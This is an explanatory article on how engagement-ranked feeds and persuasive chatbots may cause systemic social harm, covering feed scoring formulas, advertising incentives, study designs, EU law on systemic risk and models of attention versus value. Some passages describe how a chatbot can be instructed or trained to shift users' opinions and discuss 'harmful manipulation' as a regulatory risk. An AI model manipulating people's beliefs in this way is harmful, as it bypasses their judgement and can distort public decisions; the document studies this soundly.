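# Societal harms from attention-optimising platforms and AI persuasion

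## How feeds and chatbots work, and how their effects are measured

An attention-optimising platform is an online service that selects and orders what each user sees to keep them watching, reading and reacting. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X largely fit this description. AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication.

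Concern about the platforms grew through the 2010s, as ranked feeds became a common way to get news. The discussion widened to include chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics of both technologies argue that the harm extends beyond users. They say a feed that favours angry posts could make politics more hostile even for people who never open the app, and a chatbot that changes users' opinions could affect the result of an election. Sceptics reply that people have often blamed new media for problems that already existed, and that an effect on one user in a study is not enough to show an effect on a society. To assess these arguments, readers need to know roughly what feeds and chatbots do and what the available kinds of study can detect.

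### How a platform builds a feed

A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed, using predictions of how the user will react. Most of those predictions concern engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by sixteen researchers and practitioners, describes the usual steps in building a feed. The platform first removes items that break its rules. Billions of items can remain, too many to examine closely, so a first pass that needs little computation picks out a much smaller set of candidates that might interest the user. X draws its candidates both from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the platform. Australia's online safety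 regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes in *Recommender Systems* (2026) that social media feeds now contain more recommended material and less from friends and followed accounts.

For each candidate, machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. They use whatever data the platform has, including what the user clicked and lingered on before, the topic and format of the post, the time of day, the user's age and location, and often the user's browsing on other websites, which platforms collect through tracking code. Some platforms also estimate how the user would answer a survey question, such as whether an item was worth their time, or score the item itself for traits such as how informative it is or how likely it is to be spam.

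The system then has to turn several predictions into one number. In the traditional design it multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10 (these numbers are invented). A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A post with a 40% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.4, so it ranks lower. The company chooses the weights, and so decides which kinds of post do well.

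Outsiders know this arithmetic partly because Twitter (now X) published its formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes the release as the first by any major social media platform. X published newer code on 20 January 2026, according to *X's algorithm source code drops*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land. A neural network (a model with a very large number of adjustable values, fitted to data) derived from the Grok chatbot now makes the predictions, but the final score is still a weighted combination of them.

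A more complex design replaces the visible sum with a neural network. As Moehring and colleagues explain, the company assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour, labels its records with those values, and trains the network on them to predict the value of showing a given item to a given user at a given moment. The company's judgement about what a reaction is worth is then in the labels, where it is harder for an outsider to find.

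After ranking the candidates by score, the platform adjusts the order. It may break up a run of posts from the same source, or push down material that comes close to breaking the rules. Adding variety can slightly reduce engagement in the short term but still benefit the platform, because a repetitive feed may drive people away over the following months.

As the user scrolls, the platform records what they watch, skip, share or hide. These records become training data for the next version of the models. People can react only to what the feed has shown them, so the system learns their tastes from behaviour that its earlier recommendations helped to produce.

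A single app may run this process in separate systems for the main feed, suggested accounts, comments, notifications and advertisements, each with its own objective, so the term "the algorithm" is a simplification.

### Advertising and reach

Most large platforms are free to use and sell advertisers access to their users. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, just under 98%. Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by their average price, and engagement can raise both. When people spend more time in an app, the company can show them more ads. It also records more of their behaviour, which helps it target the ads better, so advertisers pay more for them. In that quarter Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier at a 12% higher average price, and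 its advertising revenue rose 27%. Its daily users grew by 3%, so most of the increase in ads came from showing more of them to each person. The published figures do not show how much of that came from longer visits and how much from showing ads more often during a visit.

The people who design the feed also face this incentive. Moehring and colleagues write that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences. They say the two main targets of TikTok's recommender are retention (whether users keep coming back) and time spent.

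An average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of Meta's apps in the third quarter of 2026, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That is more than four in ten people alive, but it includes people who only send messages on WhatsApp or Messenger, so the daily audience for Meta's ranked feeds must be smaller.

Chatbots have reached comparable size in four years. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* records that Meta had reported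 more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI a year earlier. These figures cannot be added together because one person may use all three products, and the monthly counts include people who tried a product once and left. The figures also don't measure how many conversations touch on politics or anything else on which a user might change their mind.

### How a chatbot can be set to persuade

A large language model, the software inside a chatbot, is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, adding each new fragment to the text so far. Developers turn it into a usable assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies. There are two main ways to adapt such a model for persuasion. The simpler is for whoever runs the chatbot to instruct it, often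 in text the user never sees, to argue for a given position and perhaps to fit the argument to information about the user. The other is further training, in which a developer has the model write many replies, scores each by how far it moved readers' opinions (or by a second model's estimate of that), and adjusts the network to make high-scoring replies more likely. Feed training also uses a measured human reaction as its target, but a feed mostly selects among posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes its message for one reader and can answer that reader's objections.

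### How researchers measure effects

Knowing how a system works is not enough to determine its effects, which have to be measured by comparing outcomes under different conditions. Writing about Twitter's code, the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that doubling a post's score need not double its audience, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to them.

Most research on AI persuasion uses randomised survey experiments. Researchers recruit anywhere from a few hundred to many thousand people online, ask their views on an issue, randomly assign them either to discuss it with a chatbot or to do something unrelated, and then ask their views again. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the conversation. The method is cheap, but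 its weakness is the artificial setting. Participants are usually paid to pay attention to a conversation that many of them would otherwise have left. They also know they are in a study, and they often answer the second questionnaire only minutes after the conversation.

Field experiments also assign people at random, but study them in everyday life. Researchers might pay a random half of their volunteers to leave a platform for a month, or install a browser extension that reorders their feeds. This captures real use over weeks, but it is expensive, and some participants will not do as asked. Studies of ranking are also difficult because the platforms own both the feeds and the data. Moehring and colleagues list lack of access to data, the difficulty of testing alternative designs in realistic conditions, and legal risk among the problems for outside researchers. The companies can experiment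 on their users far more easily. The working group wants them to keep "holdout" groups, users exempt from design changes for a year or more, and to publish the results, because a two-week test will miss effects that build up slowly.

Researchers sometimes use natural experiments. When a platform opens in some towns before others, or a government blocks it, they compare the people affected with those who were not. These studies can cover whole communities and several years. They assume that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event, which nobody can fully check. Many also concern a platform as it was a decade or more ago, before its present ranking system existed.

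Correlation is the most plentiful evidence about causes, and the weakest. If a survey finds that heavy users of social media are lonelier, the use may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to use it more, or something else, such as a recent move to a new city, may have caused both. Statistical adjustment helps only with the other causes that researchers thought of and measured. Correlations are still useful for finding patterns worth testing and for showing in which groups a problem is concentrated.

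Studies report their results in several units. In an invented experiment, researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to give up an app for a month and another 1,000 to carry on as usual. Afterwards, everyone rates their warmth towards the opposing political party from 0 to 100. The group that gave up the app averages 32 and the other group averages 30, a difference of 2 points.

To compare this effect with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. If the SD here is 20 points, the effect is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile.

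For yes-or-no questions, the natural unit is the percentage point. If 66% of the first group and 60% of the second would be happy to have a neighbour from the other party, the effect is 6 percentage points, or a 10% relative increase, which sounds bigger. Persuasion studies often use the same term for movement along a 0–100 scale of agreement. There, an effect of 6 points means that the average answer moved by 6, not that six people in every hundred changed sides.

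Suppose only 500 of the 1,000 people assigned to give up the app did so. The 2-point difference still compares everyone assigned to quit with everyone left alone. Researchers call it an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. If the assignment had no effect on the 500 who ignored it, and nobody in the other group quit, the average effect on those who complied was twice as large, 4 points. Excluding the 500 who ignored the assignment would be a mistake, because people who can give up an app for a month probably differ from people who cannot, and the comparison would no longer be random.

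With groups of this size and an SD of 20, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. If the two groups' averages had been equal, the data would still have been compatible with effects of up to 1.8 points in either direction. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

Larger samples solve that problem, but they don't remove another limit of almost every experiment on feeds, which is that changing one person's feed leaves everyone else's unchanged. A volunteer who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people, newspapers and politicians who write for the ranked one. As Moehring and colleagues note, ranking gives creators a reason to shape their material to win engagement. If ranking had made public debate as a whole angrier, the volunteer and the comparison group would both be exposed to that anger,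 and the experiment might show no difference between them. Such experiments estimate the effect of changing one person's feed, but the public question is usually what would happen if the system changed for everyone.

Experiments on individuals can also overstate an effect. A chatbot may shift opinions in an experiment where nobody argues back, but shift them much less in an election where both sides have chatbots and voters talk to their families. Researchers can get closer to the collective effect by randomising whole schools or towns, or by studying natural experiments in which a platform changes for an entire population at once. These designs are less precise, because a study of forty towns has only forty units to compare, however many people live in them.

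## What makes a harm systemic

An estimate of how much a feed or chatbot influences a whole population does not show what kind of harm, if any, that influence has done. Critics, regulators and judges often call harms from these products "systemic", but they use the word in at least four different senses, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

### Four ideas in one word

In the loosest sense, a harm is systemic when many people each lose something and the losses add up to a very large total. Economists would single out externalities, which are harms that fall on people who took no part in the choice that caused them. Other writers mean that a single fault affects many people at once, so their losses do not average out. Some reserve the word for harm that reinforces itself or is hard to undo. Five cases show how these meanings differ.

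| Case | Large total | Externality | Common cause | Reinforces itself or is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | Yes | In part | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard to reverse |
| A bank run | Often | Yes | Sometimes | Reinforces itself |
| A one-point opinion shift in every voter | Not person by person | Yes, if it changes a result | Yes | Depends on the result |
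| One person ruined by a scam | No | Slight | No | For the victim only |

Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but a crash in one city does not make a crash in another more likely. Some of the people killed are pedestrians, so part of the harm is an externality. Governments have cut the death rate with seat belts, safer junctions and drink-driving laws. The number of deaths is enough to justify action, and calling the harm systemic adds little.

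For much of the twentieth century, refiners added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and exhaust fumes carried it into air and dust. Children absorbed it whether or not their parents owned a car, and no family could clean the air by changing its own fuel. The damage was also hard to detect because nobody can notice the loss of a few IQ points in one child, so researchers had to compare large groups of children. Lead stayed in soil and bones long after sales of leaded petrol stopped.

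The harm in a bank run reinforces itself. A bank lends out most of what savers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. When savers who fear that the bank will fail withdraw their money, they give the others more reason to do the same. If enough withdraw, the bank fails, even if its loans were sound.

The opinion shift is the case closest to feeds and chatbots. Suppose voters rate a referendum proposal from 0 to 100 and support it if their rating is above 50. If the ratings are spread evenly across the scale, pushing everyone up by one point moves one voter in a hundred from opposing the proposal to supporting it, enough to turn a 49.5% defeat into a 50.5% victory. No voter loses anything they would notice. The push changes the result because a common cause moves every voter in the same direction. If a million voters each made an independent error of about one point, some upwards and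 some downwards, the errors would nearly cancel, and the average rating would typically move by about a thousandth of a point.

Whether that shift is a harm depends on how it came about, because a good speech can also move everybody by a point. People who call it harmful usually think it was caused by manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it.

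Someone who loses their life savings to a scam is far worse off than any voter in the referendum, but the harm is not systemic. Scams start to cause systemic harm when they are so common that people stop believing genuine calls from their bank, because the fraudsters have then damaged something everyone relied on.

For feeds and chatbots, the most useful definition of systemic harm is harm to a society's shared institutions, knowledge or relations that either spreads beyond the people directly exposed or cannot be corrected by their own choices. A harm is not systemic just because its total is large. Leaded petrol fits this definition imperfectly, because it damaged air and bodies more than institutions, but it is a good example of a harm that individual choice cannot correct.

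### The Digital Services Act and the Amazon case

European Union law is broader. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, gives no definition of systemic risk. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 34(1), their providers must "identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from the design or functioning of the service, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it. The article lists four categories:

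- the dissemination of illegal content through the service;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular dignity, privacy, data protection, free expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being.

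Article 35 then requires mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and fit the specific risks. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the European Commission, explains that providers must repeat the assessment every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. They must pay particular attention to how their measures affect fundamental rights. Other articles require independent audits, data access for researchers and an option to use each recommender system without profiling.

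These duties now cover part of the chatbot market. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the EU and that the duties apply to its search function.

The EU General Court (2025) gave the first substantial judicial reading of "systemic" in *Amazon v Commission*, decided on 19 November 2025. Amazon had asked the court to annul the decision that listed its store as a very large platform. It argued that banks pose systemic risks because their businesses are interconnected and together form a global financial system, whereas marketplaces do not depend on one another, so they form no system and there is no contagion. The court rejected the comparison. It held that the law aims to reduce risks to "society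 as a whole" that could affect "a significant part of the population of the European Union". A marketplace can pose such a risk whether or not it belongs to a system.

In *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, Palumbo concludes that, on this reading, scale and impact determine whether a risk is systemic, and connections between companies count only if they add to either. In *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, Stanescu (2026) accepts that contagion is no longer necessary but thinks that much of the model from financial regulation still applies. As in banking, the law singles out the largest actors, subjects them to supervision before harm occurs and leaves the legislature wide discretion. Palumbo also infers from the court's wording that the four categories are a complete list, while Stanescu regards that question as open.

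The judgment is not evidence that platforms harm society, because the court applied a lenient test. It asked only whether legislators had made a "manifest error" in thinking that large marketplaces may give rise to such risks. Amazon claimed that dangerous products do not spread faster on larger platforms, but the court rejected this because Amazon had produced no evidence. The judgment is also not final. Amazon has appealed, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission has appealed too, objecting that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge certain provisions in that way.

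The court's test mainly concerns reach. A harm like road deaths, with a large total but no contagion or feedback, could meet it, so a risk can be systemic in EU law without being systemic in the narrower sense.

### The AI Act and harmful manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). The definition covers general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, and sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, public security, health, safety or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products and services that other companies build on the models.

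High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this link to the most advanced models is a conceptual error, because older and smaller models can also do severe damage. Their example is ordinary image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures. A model can also drop out of the definition when competitors overtake it, even though its users and risks have not changed. The criticism applies to persuasion too, since a campaign could train a modest model to argue its case and deploy it to millions of voters without any capability unique to the most advanced systems.

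The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary guidance that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It specifies four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It particularly emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people do not know about or could not reasonably detect.

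Under the Code's wording, a chatbot that misled a single central banker could qualify. The DSA, by contrast, starts from the number of users. The Code's description also depends heavily on what "distortion" means. It lists persuasion among the means, but a model that persuades people with true and relevant reasons has not distorted anything. Hacker and colleagues report that the Code also names characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, including high speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. These are close to the idea of self-reinforcing harm.

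### Finance and a framework for AI

Hacker and colleagues trace the term's longer and narrower history in finance. The EU's 2010 regulation on financial oversight defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. In a much-cited definition, the economists Kaufman and Scott contrast the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its parts. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz emphasises a chain of losses that starts with one event and spreads from institution to institution. These writers had in mind episodes like those of the 1930s, when local bank failures brought down banks elsewhere.

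The comparison with platforms is useful up to a point, because anger or a rumour can spread between people much as fear spreads between savers. But bank regulators can look up how much one bank owes another and how much capital each holds, and they know what it means for a bank to fail. Public debate has no equivalent measures, and nobody has agreed on a level of trust or civility below which a democracy has failed, so claims of a coming collapse are much harder to test.

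Hacker and colleagues keep part of the financial idea and loosen the rest. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems they draw four criteria:

- the scale and scope of the expected damage;
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals;
- potential irreversibility;
- complexity, such as interconnections that let a local failure cascade.

They also distinguish four levels at which the problem can arise. The first is a single model used so widely that its faults affect many people at once. If a popular chatbot slightly favoured one side of a public question, all its users would get the same bias. The second is multiple models that fail alike because their developers used similar data or designs. Checking one chatbot's answer against another's might then help little. The third is the combination of a model with a platform, and their examples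 include feeds that optimise for engagement. The fourth is the use of AI inside institutions, such as when police forces rely on software that predicts crime from biased records.

The criteria are a good checklist, and they require more than reach. But the framework has no thresholds, and it is not yet clear which contested cases it would exclude. Hacker and colleagues applied it to three (discrimination at scale, false statements by chatbots, and environmental damage) and judged all three systemic. They do exclude isolated errors. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children, and they write that even a harm this serious may not be systemic if it remains exceptional. Feeds are a harder test. They say that feeds optimised for engagement create echo chambers that may erode public discourse, but they offer this as an illustration and do not measure it.

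### What European regulators record

The DSA requires a yearly report on the "most prominent and recurrent" systemic risks, and the Board published the first on 18 November 2025. The risks it names include child sexual abuse material, dangerous or counterfeit products and threats to minors, according to a summary by Poland's regulator, UKE (*First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, 2025). *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, from PubAffairs Bruxelles, also lists mental health and the impact of generative AI among the main findings. According to the legal news service eucrim, the report emphasises the design, functioning and large-scale effects of platforms rather than individual pieces of content.

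The European Board for Digital Services adopted the second report on 1 July 2026. It is based on the companies' own assessments of 23 platforms and 2 search engines, on audits, and on submissions from researchers, civil society groups and national authorities. It covers risks ranging from unsafe toys and terrorist content to fake reviews and health misinformation. The risks to civic discourse and elections include false information about when and how to vote, baseless claims of fraud, harassment of politicians and journalists, intimidation of voters and covert foreign interference. The risks to well-being include compulsive use, the concern behind the Commission's case against TikTok. Risks to minors and financial scams are among the most prominent. Some civil society groups pointed out that fraudsters carry on when a platform removes a fraudulent advertisement but leaves their accounts in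 place, which makes scams a problem of how the service works as well as of individual crimes.

Recommender systems appear throughout as a risk factor. An association of European fact-checkers told the Board that engagement-based revenue rewards emotional and divisive stories, which recommender systems then amplify. The Board itself writes that engagement-based recommender systems may lead to addiction-like behaviour even if nothing they show is harmful.

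The Board catalogues risks of harm, which it distinguishes from harm that has occurred, and states that it does not give an overview of risks that have materialised. A risk is "recurrent" if companies and outside groups keep reporting it. Companies have reason to list every foreseeable risk, because regulators can fault them for omissions, and reason to describe each one mildly. How often a risk appears in these documents is therefore a poor measure of how much damage it does.

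### The argument in four premises

A case that feeds and persuasive AI do systemic harm needs a mechanism as well as a list of worries. Put step by step, it runs:

1. Selecting for attention gives people something other than what they would choose on reflection.
2. That selection, or deliberate persuasion, changes people's beliefs, feelings or conduct.
3. The change reaches enough people, and nothing offsets it.
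4. The effects spread to others, coincide or reinforce themselves, so individual choice does not correct them.

The premise about reflection matters most when the supposed victims are the users themselves. If people would still choose their feed after careful thought, it is hard to say that the platform has wronged them. They could still be harming others, as motorists who were content with cheap leaded fuel did. The premise is not needed to assess deliberate persuasion by a chatbot, because the operator wants to change people's minds, not hold their attention. That assessment depends on whether the chatbot engages people's judgement or bypasses it.

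Randomised experiments can directly test whether feeds or chatbots change people. The difficulty is choosing which outcome to measure, because a feed may make people angrier for an afternoon without changing how they vote or treat their neighbours.

The effect of persuasion on a whole population depends on how many people it reaches and how much of it is offset. A chatbot that moves its users by five points but talks to one voter in fifty moves the average voter by a tenth of a point. That effect shrinks further as opponents respond, memories fade and people learn to discount what they hear. But offsetting can fail, for instance if one side has much more money or controls the platform.

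The last premise separates a systemic harm from a merely widespread one. An effect spreads if it reaches people who have never opened an app, for example by making their relatives or politicians more hostile. Effects coincide if the same system pushes everyone in one direction, as in the referendum example. They reinforce themselves if publishers learn to write for the feed and the feed then trains on readers' reactions, or if small changes from AI build up too slowly for anyone to notice a turning point. Experiments that change one person's feed at a time provide the least evidence about this premise.

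If the first three premises hold and the last fails, there is still a harm, perhaps a large one. It would resemble the harm from unhealthy food, and warnings, better default settings or quitting might deal with most of it. If the last premise also holds, quitting only partly protects the person who quits.

The argument depends on every premise, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 40% chance. The argument may also be stronger for some alleged harms than for others. Evidence that feeds harm sleep, for example, doesn't show whether chatbots can swing elections.

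### Who decides what counts as a risk

Critics of the concept fear that officials can stretch it to cover speech they dislike. Griffin's example, in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, is disinformation. Experts, officials and companies widely treat it as one of the main systemic risks, although the law mentions it in the explanatory recitals and not in Articles 34 and 35. That consensus formed while researchers disagreed about how common false content is and whether it changes anyone's views or behaviour. At the start of the war in Gaza, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content, and civil society groups accused him of encouraging platforms to suppress political speech. Griffin also argues that the language of risk can turn a political conflict into a technical problem. For example, officials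 who treat public mistrust as a fault caused by platforms don't have to ask whether people have good reasons for it.

Palumbo, as summarised by Hacker and colleagues, raises a constitutional version of this worry. Terms such as "civic discourse" are vague and politically loaded, so whoever applies them makes political choices, and the law leaves many of those choices to private companies under the Commission's supervision. The Amazon judgment strengthens the objection, because almost any popular opinion could affect a significant part of the population, and a court that looks only for manifest errors will seldom overrule the legislature's view of what is risky.

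The European Board for Digital Services writes that risks to civic discourse are "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial, and that civic discourse includes tolerating lawful views that others find controversial. It says the risk comes from a service's design and large-scale use, not from single posts. A regulator can require a feed option that doesn't use profiling, or object to autoplay, without deciding whose opinions are correct.

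That reply is weaker for changes to how a feed ranks political material, because those changes affect which opinions people see. Some civil society groups told the Board that hiding political content is itself a risk to civic discourse. The Board's assurance is also not binding, since the Board states that its report is not guidance on compliance.

The four premises give more protection, because an official who relied on them would have to name an outcome, show that the platform or chatbot changes it, and explain why people cannot correct the change themselves. Showing that a post is false or offensive would not establish any of these things. Choosing the outcome is still a political judgement. Civil rights movements, for example, have often made politics more hostile for a time, and a regulator who treated all hostility as damage would have counted them as harmful.

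## Attention as a measure of what people want

Ranking by attention rests on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. If that holds for feeds, a platform that predicts reactions accurately gives users roughly what they would pick for themselves, and the premise that what holds people's attention differs from what they would choose on reflection is false. Critics answer that people click on, watch and argue with many things they would rather not have seen.

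### What the score leaves out

In general form, the weighted sum that ranks a feed is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is its weight. The weights can determine which of two posts ranks higher even when every prediction is correct.

In an invented small-town feed, one post is a clear guide to the new bus timetable. A typical reader has a 30% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of commenting. Another post calls for a ban on bicycles in the town centre. The same reader has a 10% chance of liking it and a 5% chance of commenting, usually to object. If asked a day later how worthwhile each post had been, readers would give the guide 7 out of 10 and the bicycle post 4. A like has a weight of 1.

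| Weight of a comment | Score of the bus guide | Score of the bicycle post |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 |

Once the weight on a comment exceeds 5, the bicycle post ranks above the guide, although nobody's tastes have changed. The formula leaves out readers' ratings unless the company also predicts survey answers and gives them a weight. Comments are an ambiguous signal because people write them to thank, correct and quarrel.

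X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The weights apply to the predicted probability of each action, not to counts of actions, so the many users who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes misread them. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to affect a post's score. A 0.01% chance of a report takes about 0.023 off the score, slightly less than a 5% chance of a like adds.

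The same formula counts the time a user will probably spend looking at a post, weighted at 0.004 per second. If the model's output is in plain seconds, ten seconds add as much to a post's score as an 8% chance of a like. Critics trust passive signals like this least. When Twitter released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the apparent absence of such signals, arguing that people can't help staring at some material they would never choose to share.

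### When more time means less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model mathematically the worry that people's attention may not reflect what they want. They start with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A host who takes the empty bowl as proof of enjoyment will refill it, even though the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

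The model gives each user two sets of preferences. The reflective self has some idea of how much it wants to see. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and it reacts faster, so if an item appeals to it the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to stop. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested;
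- W, what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time one item takes;
- q, the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more;
- p, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the user gets nothing from the feed and loses W per item, but stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the phases gives

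average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second number is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1 (invented values). The table compares two ways of making the session half as long again.

| Content | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 10 |
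| Holds the user's interest for longer (q = 0.933, p = 0) | 15 | 15 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.9, p = 0.833) | 15 | 5 |

In both cases, the company sees sessions grow from 10 items to 15, but the user is 50% better off in one and 50% worse off in the other. The company can't tell which is which from the session record. Longer sessions give the user less value when the extra time goes to items they can't resist but no longer want.

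If the company keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until they reach 20 items, where the value to the user is zero. If the content becomes any more moreish than that, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreish content isn't always bad, since people often enjoy what grips them. In the same example, suppose the value of an item rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The user then does best with sessions of about 12 items, which are worth 14.7 in total. A company that maximises session length will extend sessions to about 29 items, which together are worth nothing to the user. Engagement is therefore a good guide to what the user wants only up to about 12 items, and the company can't identify that point from its engagement data.

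Time spent watching can also be a poor measure of value when people aren't acting on impulse. Someone may watch a series of long instructional videos when they would have been happier with one short video.

In the model, the platform goes wrong even though it wants only to make users happy, because it can't observe happiness. A well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed from the same data would make the same mistake. The model also assumes that users correctly forecast the value of a visit and stay away if it is negative. This assumption favours platforms, because people who underestimate how long they will stay, a problem studied in research on self-control, could lose more than the model allows. The model holds tastes fixed, so it leaves out systems that change what people want. Because it is theoretical, it can show that attention and value may diverge but not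 how often they do.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made the best-documented attempt to make ranking weights reflect what users value. In late 2017 its users were commenting, liking and resharing less. The company devised a new ranking target, "meaningful social interactions", in little more than a month and launched it in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

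In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents about the change. Metz lists the point values in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a report for CNN. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

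Facebook had some evidence for these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and it used experiments to predict how much people would post after getting extra likes or comments. The document doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments, as Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society noticed, so a furious paragraph earned the same 30 points as a kind one.

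Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that people spent less time on the platform in tests in August 2018, as Facebook had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. (According to a later internal note quoted by Metz, time in the News Feed rose.) Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but when the company surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. The model predicts this combination of better engagement figures and worse ratings when a change appeals to impulse. However, the press accounts don't give the size of the decline or compare these users with others whose feeds had stayed the same.

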